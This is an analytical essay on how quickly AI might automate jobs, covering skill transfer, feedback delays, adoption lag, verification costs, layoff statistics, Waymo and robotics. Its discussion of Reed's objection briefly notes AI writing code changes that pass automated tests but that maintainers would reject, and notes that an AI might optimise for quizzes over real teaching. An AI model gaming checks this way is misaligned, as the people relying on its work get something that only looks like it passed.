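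The scores also bear on Patel's complaint that models can't learn on the job and that written notes are a poor substitute. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning, 37 points more than when it had only its notes. So the notes left out a good deal of useful information even in games whose rules fit on a page, and an editor's sense of what a client likes is much harder to write down. But keeping the reasoning was enough for a nearly perfect score, with no change to the model's weights. It is unclear whether that would still work after six months in a job.

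*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its new ability is. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, suspects the ability will work best where results are easy to check. The games are a very favourable case because they respond to every move at once, winning is unambiguous, and a company can generate as many practice games as it can think of. If targeted training produced the gain, AI companies can largely master such a field within about six months. If better learning produced it, the same ability might help with real work, but that needs to be tested on real work.

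### Building the practice one field at a time

Field-by-field training is the closest of the three routes to what companies already do. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes a market for training environments. At Mechanize, one of the sellers, one engineer spends a week building each environment around a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills do not spread easily, because companies would otherwise have no reason to pay for such narrow fixes.

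Building the training environments would be an enormous job for people, but it might not be for AI. Suppose that each of the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET catalogue needed ten environments, and that each environment took one engineer a week to build. A thousand human engineers would need about three and a half years. A thousand AI engineers working 30 times as fast, the speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland require of a superhuman coder, would need about six weeks. The bottleneck would then be knowing what to reward, rather than writing the software.

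An AI researcher need not have a skill itself to improve that skill in its successor. When critics asked whether it must be a superhuman writer to improve its successor's writing, Greenblatt replied that human researchers improve models' writing without being great novelists. A model might also set its own exercises. A student with a textbook can often pose a question she can't yet answer and recognise a good answer when she finds one. If a model could do the same, each round of training would prepare it to pose harder questions. But a model with no practical experience in a field, such as teaching, may not know which questions matter, or may accept an answer that only sounds right.

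A good result in a new field would not by itself show that a skill had transferred. Suppose a model known for its mathematics solved physics problems whose solutions nobody had published. It could not have memorised the solutions, but it might have practised on thousands of similar problems. The difference between transfer and targeted training may hardly matter to a physicist, but it matters a great deal to a teacher. A skill that transferred from mathematics to physics might eventually transfer to teaching too, whereas practice on physics problems would not help a model teach.

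### Reed's objection

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in everything else. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and an AI confined to a data centre can't practise most things. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

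He then considers the obvious replies, arguing that better sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant examples to learn from, and that simulation doesn't help if nobody in the data centre can tell whether it is accurate. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated research department would get ever higher scores on its own tests and mistake this for progress, which is the "Goodhart singularity" of his title. For example, AI already writes software changes that pass automated tests but that maintainers would reject.

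Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so thinking beforehand can't replace putting a product on sale. Reed compares this to a twelve-hour board game he plays. He spends weeks preparing elaborate strategies, but they fail within minutes because the other players do something he didn't expect.

Reed admits that some of this is guesswork, and his examples are very hard tasks: designing better drones for a war, running one of the world's largest companies and becoming president of the United States. The sudden-jump argument requires only that AI do most ordinary jobs acceptably, and many of those jobs leave good records. An insurer, for example, has files on old claims, the decisions its staff made and the complaints that followed. These files aren't on the internet, but an AI company could buy access to them. Negotiating access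 would take time, so Reed's argument still supports a delay, though a shorter one than his examples suggest.

His reply on sample efficiency is also incomplete. Every learner needs some experience, but a good one needs very little. A new employee with no experience of the firm becomes useful within months. An AI that learned as well would also have to start work before it became good at the job, but it would learn quickly, and copies could share what they learned. The jump would then begin when companies deployed the AI rather than when they invented it.

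Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. ARC-AGI-3 at least lets them compare methods on invented puzzle games. Goodhart's law still applies, because the method that learns these games fastest may not learn a job fastest.

### What lets a skill spread quickly

Both sides could agree on what makes a field easy for automated researchers to master. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the underlying model must already know enough about the field, and the field must give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Reed's argument and the practicalities of training add further requirements.

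For skill at AI research to carry over to another field, results in that field should be checkable, so that training can reward the right thing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models lag in fields where results are hard to check, and suggests that winning an essay competition with human judges would be a sign of progress. The field should also have records of people doing the work, or a simulation good enough to replace the records, and feedback should arrive soon. The model needs the context a worker would have, including what nobody has written down. The company training the model needs enough computing power, especially for long tasks. Ten thousand practice attempts at a task that takes the model ten minutes take about 1,700 hours of running time, while the same number at a ten-hour task take 100,000 hours.

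The delay before feedback limits how fast a skill can be learned, however fast the learner thinks. Suppose mastering a skill takes twenty rounds of trial and feedback, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If feedback takes a minute, the twenty rounds take twenty minutes. If it takes four months, about a school term, they take nearly seven years. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would finish its analysis sooner after each term, but it would still have to wait months for the next results.

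Running a thousand trials in parallel would let researchers learn more from each round, though a term would still take just as long. If they then needed only five rounds instead of twenty, the wait would fall from seven years to twenty months. Better sample efficiency could also reduce the number of rounds, but at least one real round would remain, so the minimum is four months. With a good simulation, seventeen of the twenty rounds might take hardly any time, and the three real ones would take a year. If the simulation is wrong, though, researchers will find out in the first real round and have to redo much of the work.

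Old records are especially valuable because no one has to wait for the results. A model could study ten years of exam results in an afternoon. But those results reflect what human teachers did, so they are a poor guide to methods that no teacher has tried. A company could also use a quicker signal, such as a weekly quiz. Twenty rounds of feedback would then take twenty weeks, but the AI might learn to prepare children for quizzes instead of teaching them well.

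### A programmer, a trial lawyer and a schoolteacher

A programmer's work meets nearly all of these conditions. Public code is abundant, automated tests can often check a change within minutes, and the project contains much of the context. An AI can also experiment on a copy of the program instead of a simulation, because the copy behaves like the original. Some things still take a long time to learn, such as whether customers like a new feature or whether the code will be easy to change in three years. An AI could therefore do most of the programming well before it could take full responsibility for a product.

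A trial lawyer's work divides more sharply between written work, which is easier for a model to learn, and courtroom work, which is much harder. Published judgments provide a great deal of text, and a computer can check whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. Reed counts some legal work among the exceptions to his argument, because an AI company has legal work of its own to practise on. In the courtroom, a case may take years, many end in a confidential settlement, and nobody can rerun a trial to see whether a different cross-examination would have changed the verdict. A company could have models play the judge, the witnesses and the other side, and run thousands of simulated trials overnight. That would probably teach a model to anticipate objections, but it might also teach it to persuade other models, which may not help much with human jurors.

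A schoolteacher's lesson plans and marking are mostly text, and an experienced colleague can judge them quickly. Feedback on an explanation can also come quickly if the pupil works on a computer, because the next exercise shows whether it helped. An AI tutor could try different explanations with thousands of pupils at once. But a teacher also wants children to remember fractions next year, keep trying when they are bored and get on with one another. Those results take terms or years to appear and depend on much besides the teacher, including who has fallen out with whom and which child hasn't had breakfast. Schools record little of this context, and parents may have good reasons for not wanting them to record more.

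In all three jobs, automated research could soon improve the parts that happen in text and give quick feedback. If skill at AI research doesn't carry over directly, the other parts would improve only as fast as courts and school terms allow. AI would then become able to do much of each job fairly suddenly but take years to learn the rest, unless a fix common to all three jobs let it learn from a handful of cases, as people do.

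In a field where feedback is slow and AI can learn only from real cases, someone also has to adopt it while it is still mediocre. The sudden-jump argument assumes instead that employers adopt AI after it becomes good at a job. Some employers will adopt it early if the first versions are cheap and their mistakes are harmless, but a client facing prison has no reason to help train an inexperienced AI lawyer. Reed suggests that AI companies may get around reluctant customers by entering one industry after another and running the businesses themselves. That would give them real cases to learn from, but the cases wouldn't finish any sooner.

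## How long employers take to put capable AI to work

Little changes for the people who do a job until their employer hands the work over to AI, however good AI becomes at it. The *adoption lag* is the time between AI being able to do some work and employers using it for that work. Step 4 of the sudden-jump argument requires this lag to be short. Office work should have the shortest lag, because it already happens on computers and doesn't require robots.

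### From a new model to a reorganised office

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long lag because an invention has to become a product, find users and then change how organisations work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses software as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early users make simple apps with it. The full effect comes only when people can have software tailored closely to them.

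Different things limit the pace at each stage. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's step-by-step reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when OpenAI improved the product so that GPT-5 chose the right model automatically. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help farmers get useful advice from its models. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

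Slow adoption might also slow research. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the theory, points out that superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think research advances by learning from real use. If they are right, a laboratory can't develop AI very far beyond what its customers are using.

But a firm's first adoption of AI is probably much slower than its later upgrades. An insurer may need three years to connect an AI agent to its claims system, decide what the agent is allowed to do and train staff to supervise it, but then may need only an afternoon to replace the agent's model with a better one. The years firms now spend adopting mediocre AI could therefore shorten the delay in adopting much better AI, at least for the same kind of work.

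### The work that is hard to specify

Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His main reason is that tasks are only part of a job. He divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the execution. Somebody still has to find out what the customer needs, decide what the product should do, fit the result into the customer's systems and take responsibility if it fails. Most of this work happens between the tasks listed in a job description, and it is hard to specify well enough for training or testing an AI.

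He compares the change to what engines did for sailors. In a rowing boat, the person who rows also steers. Engines took over the rowing, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialists who work out where it should go and how to get there.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could do this work from vague instructions, as people do, perhaps by interviewing the customers, noticing what they leave out and drafting the specification. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reply that once a firm can delegate a decision to AI, its rivals can too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They add that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, even if the technical barriers disappear. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, as they acknowledge,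 and a government or an industry could choose differently.

Narayanan's claim about laboratories is harder to defend for reliability, which he lists among the barriers they won't solve. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes getting the same result on repeated runs, coping with small changes in the environment, recognising one's own failures and failing in ways that people can undo. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or trusted with high stakes, but not all three. This is a good explanation of slow adoption so far. But reliability is largely a property of the AI, and if a new model were far more reliable, a great many employers would all at once lose one of their main reasons for waiting.

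### The drop-in remote worker

An AI that could serve as a drop-in remote worker would spare employers the long reorganisation that Narayanan expects. Offices already have a routine for new employees, who get an account, a manager and a few weeks to learn how things work. An AI that could use the same software, read the same files and ask the same questions would fit into that routine.

AI would also be cheap to employ. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review of the opposing camps for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the attractions supporters see. They say AI can do many tasks for less than a person charges, work at any hour, and cost the employer nothing in health insurance or payroll taxes. Top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, so the incentive to replace some of those hours is immense. Training costs would also fall, because only the first copy of an AI would have to learn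 the job.

In theory, employers who are slow to adopt AI will lose business to competitors that use it. Suppose an accountancy firm spends $70 of every $100 it earns on staff and $20 on everything else, leaving a profit of $10. A new firm whose AI does the staff's work for a tenth of the cost could charge $50 for the same service, spend $27 and keep $23. If it starts with 1% of the market and doubles in size every six months, it will have 64% after three years. That is far quicker than the decades Narayanan expects, but slower than the few months that a sudden jump requires. Licences, long contracts and customers who distrust a newcomer would slow the firm's growth.

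Only some of this case depends on jaggedness ending. The claim that employers need not reorganise depends on it, because a job description assumes someone who can do the whole job. If AI can do only nineteen of a job's twenty tasks, the employer has to redesign the job. An uneven system can still be copied, but every copy has the same weakness, whereas a thousand human employees rarely all make the same mistake.

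New firms can undercut old ones even while AI is uneven, by designing the business around its weaknesses and hiring a few people for whatever it does badly. Some investors are trying a version of this by buying businesses such as dental practices and accounting firms and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to tell whether this is more than hype. If it works, firms would adopt AI rapidly without needing a drop-in AI worker.

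### What it costs to check the work

Even a cheap AI is expensive if someone has to read everything it produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat this as a separate limit on automation. In their model, the two costs of giving a task to AI are

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before errors show / expert's experience.

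Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate but does not change the cost to verify. Verification costs more when errors take a long time to show, because the expert remains responsible for the result until then. For an investment, that may take years. Experienced people can often spot a bad result early, but they charge more, and expert checking gets more expensive if their wages rise faster than their checking speeds up. These formulas organise the argument rather than measure anything, since nobody has measured "complexity" or "experience" in units that would fit them. They help explain why AI caught on first in chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

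Suppose an analyst who costs $100 an hour takes two hours to write a memo, and half an hour to check one that an AI wrote for $2. Using the AI cuts the cost of a memo from $200 to $52. If the AI then becomes a hundred times cheaper, the cost falls only to $50.02. If the firm could instead safely check just one memo in ten, the average cost would fall to $7, even with the AI still charging $2 a memo.

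Spot checks are much riskier when the AI's abilities are uneven. A jagged system may write excellent ordinary memos but fail on unusual ones, so a sample of only ordinary memos would not reveal those failures. Tawil points out that a model may be right 99% of the time and still require people to check all of its work in many cases. A more even system would therefore reduce the amount of checking needed as well as the number of mistakes. Having a second AI check the work helps less than one might hope, because it may miss the same mistakes as the first.

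High checking costs slow adoption only where employers insist on checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that a firm may profit from using AI it can't afford to verify, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Expensive checking could then make adoption reckless rather than slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents make the news because they are unusual, but they also say the lack of data on how often agents are badly supervised is one of the most serious gaps in the evidence.

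Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. People become experts partly by doing routine tasks, so firms that give these tasks to AI will train fewer of the experts they later need to do the checking.

### A hundred patients in Utah

In some fields a regulator decides how much checking is enough. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions after the AI has prescribed, and from then on checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200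 common medicines for chronic conditions.

A better model would not shorten these stages, because the rules define them by number of patients. The pilot could still move quickly if many people sign up. Extending the permission to riskier drugs and other conditions will probably be slower, since each may need its own evidence. Caution is reasonable because if a treatment decision seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500.

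Utah's approach also shows that regulation can make adoption possible. Without the state's permission, the delay in adopting AI for this work would be indefinite, however capable the AI was.

### Software engineers after AI learned to code

Software engineering is the best precedent so far, because AI is very good at coding, engineers adopted it early and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who compared the employment of American software engineers with an estimate of what it would have been without AI. Employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than in the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, and note that the method misses people who left to work for themselves. But the effect is substantial, since three years of it would leave employment about 9% lower than without AI.

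Another study they cite, of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, suggests why the effect wasn't larger. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. If eight times the code means coding went eight times as fast, which is a generous assumption, Amdahl's law implies coding had been only about a quarter of the work. Even instant coding would then have raised releases by only 36%. Earlier surveys found developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time on coding, so a quarter is plausible.

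Companies have nevertheless blamed AI for large layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations in several cases. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. The press blamed AI for 3,000 job cuts at Intuit, but the chief executive denied it. Financial pressure doesn't mean AI played no part, since a company that needs to save money has more reason to try it.

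The precedent may also be too encouraging for other occupations. When software gets cheaper, people want much more of it, which creates work for engineers, but few companies would run payroll ten times as often because each run cost less. The evidence also comes from before June 2026, when agents were considerably weaker than they are now.

### Young workers

If employers respond to AI by hiring less instead of firing workers, young workers should feel the effects first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms over several years and compared age groups within occupations. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic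 policy institute at Stanford, employment of older people in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew, and other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

The timing raises doubts because some of those studies date the effect from 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and few employers could have reorganised their hiring around it by then. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which hurt hiring at technology companies. However, Catalini and colleagues note that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where people use it mainly as an aid. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that pattern, although the two groups of occupations may differ in other ways.

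A Brookings review concludes that the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The American Enterprise Institute describes the fall in employment among 20-to-24-year-olds in roles exposed to AI as modest, and thinks firms are raising their hiring standards to get people who can contribute immediately. The payroll study also tracks a fixed set of firms, so it would miss young people who found work at companies started during the period.

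Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would be gradual. A firm that stops hiring juniors shrinks only as fast as its staff leave. It also keeps the older employees who know how things work, which is useful while AI still needs supervision.

### Adoption, layoffs and employment

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet, according to research cited in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. But people can try a tool without handing a job over to it. The small share of working hours that Narayanan reported comes from an August 2024 survey, so it is a poor estimate of how much work people hand over today.

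Some employers are cutting staff before AI can do the work. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large cuts in staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Jobs could therefore disappear quickly because of a forecast, and some of them might come back if the forecast is wrong.

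The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts in November, the highest total for that month since 2022, and 692,510 for the year to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier. The firm's figures for AI appear in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

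| Cuts that employers attributed to AI | Number | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| Since counting began in 2023 | 214,218 | not given |

The number for the year had risen by 160%, which implies that AI's share was about 5% in the same months of 2025. Part of the increase in its share comes from the fall in other layoffs. The monthly numbers also vary widely, and November's was more than sixteen times October's. However, employers in more industries may be starting to cite AI. Challenger's chief revenue officer, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), said that insurers and makers of consumer products now cite it too, and connect it to long-term plans for how they work. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30%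 by 2030.

By contrast, companies rarely cite technology in legal filings about layoffs in New York. Since March 2025, the state has required companies reporting mass layoffs to say whether technology was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers, or about 0.2%. Executives may like to tell investors that AI made staff unnecessary but be much more careful on an official form. That caution could also lead companies to leave out real cases, so the true share is very uncertain. Even if every announcement were accurate, this year's 142,393 cuts would be less than 0.1% of American jobs.

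Overall employment has not collapsed. In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found no "discernible disruption" in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared, and most of the shifts they saw had begun by 2021 (Nolan, 2025). In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

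Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes to about 178,000 people leaving the workforce. Someone who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another doesn't count as unemployed, though people also leave to retire or study. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. Total employment therefore reflects both jobs lost to AI and jobs gained building equipment for it, so a small change in the total could hide larger changes in both.

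### Slow organisations or weak systems

None of these numbers shows how much of the delay is due to slow employers and how much to AI that isn't yet good enough. In *Position*, Lee (2026) explains why better statistics alone may not solve this problem. AI keeps changing, so a relationship between capability and employment that held for one generation of models may fail for the next. Cause and effect also run in both directions. For example, hospitals that can't find enough radiologists have a strong reason to buy AI that reads scans. Use of AI and demand for radiologists would then rise together, even if each scan needed less of a radiologist's time.

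Radiology and translation are still the best evidence for Narayanan's supporters. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. Narayanan says that machine translation was nearly as good as people almost ten years ago, and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. But these systems were good at one central task. They could not phone a client to ask what an ambiguous clause meant, or explain a scan to a worried surgeon. Both cases show what happens when AI masters most of the visible work in a job but not the rest, and people who predict a sudden jump expect AI to master the rest too.

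A fairer test would follow firms that have already connected AI agents to their systems and trained people to supervise them. If a much more reliable model arrived and these firms handed over most of the remaining work to AI within months, that would suggest weaker models had been holding them back. If they still handed over only a little more each year, Narayanan's explanation would look much stronger, because they would have no technical reason to wait.

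## Physical work, from driving to robots

A firm that already uses AI agents can switch them to a better model in an afternoon, but driving a lorry or lifting a patient also takes a machine, which someone has to build, test and pay for. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. The other 63% of jobs, with 54% of wages, require someone to be there in person. The share of jobs that require this is even larger in poorer countries.

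The share of work that AI could take over without a body may be even smaller. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to classify tasks instead of jobs. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Epoch AI suggests that Dingel and Neiman's figure is higher because they asked what people could do from home during a pandemic, when a video call could replace a visit to the doctor.

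If AI mastered every remote task overnight, people would still have about two-thirds of tasks to do. How much this would limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution in the weak-link formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that is infinitely productive at 34% of the work raises output by 52%. Epoch AI gets roughly a doubling at the same elasticity because it assumes half the displaced workers move into in-person work. It prefers a much higher elasticity, at which output grows more than tenfold.

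Epoch AI's main evidence is that American output fell by only 9.2% in early 2020, although about a third of workers had switched to working from home. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may only show that much office work never needed an office. We can learn little from it about whether more software can make up for a shortage of plumbers.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the longest-running attempt to automate one everyday physical task. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself, and the best one managed about seven. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, but Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

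Engineers spent much of that time on rare situations, such as a mattress falling off a van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. The car will then meet a rare situation about every 10,000 miles. If engineers solve a hundred of these kinds, the average distance between rare situations the car can't handle rises only to about 11,100 miles.

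Once the cars worked, Waymo expanded one city at a time. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By October 2026 it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It also expands within cities, and in a single week it added nearly 250 square miles across five of them (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

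Waymo's fleet is still small. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October, and the company plans to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). State data show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier, much slower growth than the company's 25-fold increase between 2023 and 2025.

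Waymo's cars have a very good safety record. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo adjusts the comparison for where its cars drive, and the crash reports are public. But as Quartz (2026) notes, the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

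Deaths are too rare for even this record to establish much about the death rate. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace they would take 15 months to drive that far, and a substantially different driving system would need new evidence.

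### What held the cars back

Capability probably explains most of the delay before 2020. Arizona placed few restrictions on driverless cars, yet people in Phoenix had to wait until 2020 for a driverless service. Capability also limits the service today. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars about four times per 100 rides in California last summer. Those rides don't meet the strict definition of task automation, although one remote worker can presumably look after many cars.

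Regulation has affected where Waymo operates more than how many cars it runs. In August 2026, California's regulator approved an expansion that includes Sacramento and San Diego, where Waymo needed permission to operate commercially. But Waymo's largest fleet is also in California, with more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco in September, compared with more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). If rules were the main limit on fleet size, one would expect Phoenix to have more cars than San Francisco.

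Building the fleet has become a larger part of the delay. Waymo borrowed $5 billion this autumn, partly to buy cars. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo was not always short of cars, however. In the same quarter, its Californian cars drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides, and 48% of their miles were without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or a pause of more than two months in freeway driving may have left the cars badly distributed.

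A sudden improvement in software can spread quickly through physical work wherever suitable machines already exist. If a perfect driving system appeared tomorrow, Waymo would have only about 4,000 cars to put it in. But millions of Teslas already have cameras and computer-controlled steering, so a software update could in principle make them driverless almost at once, if their sensors are good enough and regulators agree.

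### Robots in 2026

Few such machines exist for most other physical work. Factories have more than 4 million robots, according to *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026), but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed. A modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people.

General-purpose robots are meant to handle varied tasks without being reprogrammed for each. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Fang and colleagues estimate that robots can do about 95% of the work of picking up and placing rigid electronic parts, but only 30 to 50% of work with flexible cables and tight connectors. These estimates are rough, but they fit the low success rate of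 robots on household tasks, where many objects are soft or oddly shaped.

Robots must also be extremely reliable to work without people nearby. On a production line with 50 stations, each working correctly 99% of the time, only 61% of cycles finish without a fault (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per station the figure is 95%, and at 99.99% it is 99.5%. Fang and colleagues expect a factory to need staff on site almost continuously at 99% per station, but only occasional remote help at 99.99%. A small improvement in the robots' reliability could therefore remove many jobs at once, as in the O-ring examples.

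Training data are harder to get for robots than for language models, which learned from text that people had already written. Robots learn dexterity largely from recordings of people operating them by remote control, so each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time. A thousand full-time operators could record about two million hours a year. Newer models can learn some variations of a task from a few demonstrations, so each new job requires less data, but they still need broad training first.

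The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But Binder describes today's production of autonomous robots as near zero, compared with the tens of millions he thinks an AI boom would require.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Binder argues that very capable AI would remove most of these obstacles. An AI that could do every remote job would have mastered spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job, so it could also operate a robot. He thinks robot bodies are good enough, because people have used remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. AI engineers could also design simpler robots and rearrange factories around them, so that a tool might attach directly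 to a robot's arm instead of being held in a hand.

AI could make physical work more productive before robots can do it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect AI to begin by directing human workers. For example, a novice with a camera and an earpiece might wire a building by following an AI's instructions. Displaced office workers could help build the first automated factories this way.

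The explosion would come from machines that build more machines. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock (not counting electricity and repairs). Doubling the number of factories makes little sense today because nobody would be free to staff them. People also consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, whereas owners with robot workers could reinvest nearly everything.

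Binder estimated how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that with 2017 methods, these industries could double their combined output about every year at the fastest. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, since they are a small part of the total.

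This speed applies to an economy already built for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's longer series, explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. He expects total production to take several years to double after the arrival of AI that can do all human mental work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. So even a leading advocate of explosive growth expects physical work to change over years, rather than the months in *AI 2027*.

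### Construction, supplies and trials

Construction times vary enough to support both sides. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* points out that Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar range for data centres. The Colossus supercomputer took 122 days, but Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four to five years. The records show that much of the usual delay is avoidable, and robots could work through the night. But a builder can set a record by getting scarce transformers and skilled crews before everyone else, which thousands of builders can't all do in the same year.

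Long construction times don't rule out fast growth if investors plan far enough ahead. If robot production doubles every year and a mine takes three years to open, the mines that companies start today must supply enough material for eight times today's robot production. Few investors would pay for that much capacity before they had seen the demand, and those who waited would delay everyone else.

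Chips may be another bottleneck. A commenter on the first part of Binder's series thought advanced chip production might be especially hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them. But chips could still limit production however little they cost, and Binder accepts that his tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

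Physical trials would slow the automation of some kinds of work much more than others. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes a minute, a hundred robots can finish in five hours. Box-folding robots could therefore improve very quickly, while self-driving cars need hundreds of millions of miles of driving and a new building material may need years of exposure to weather.

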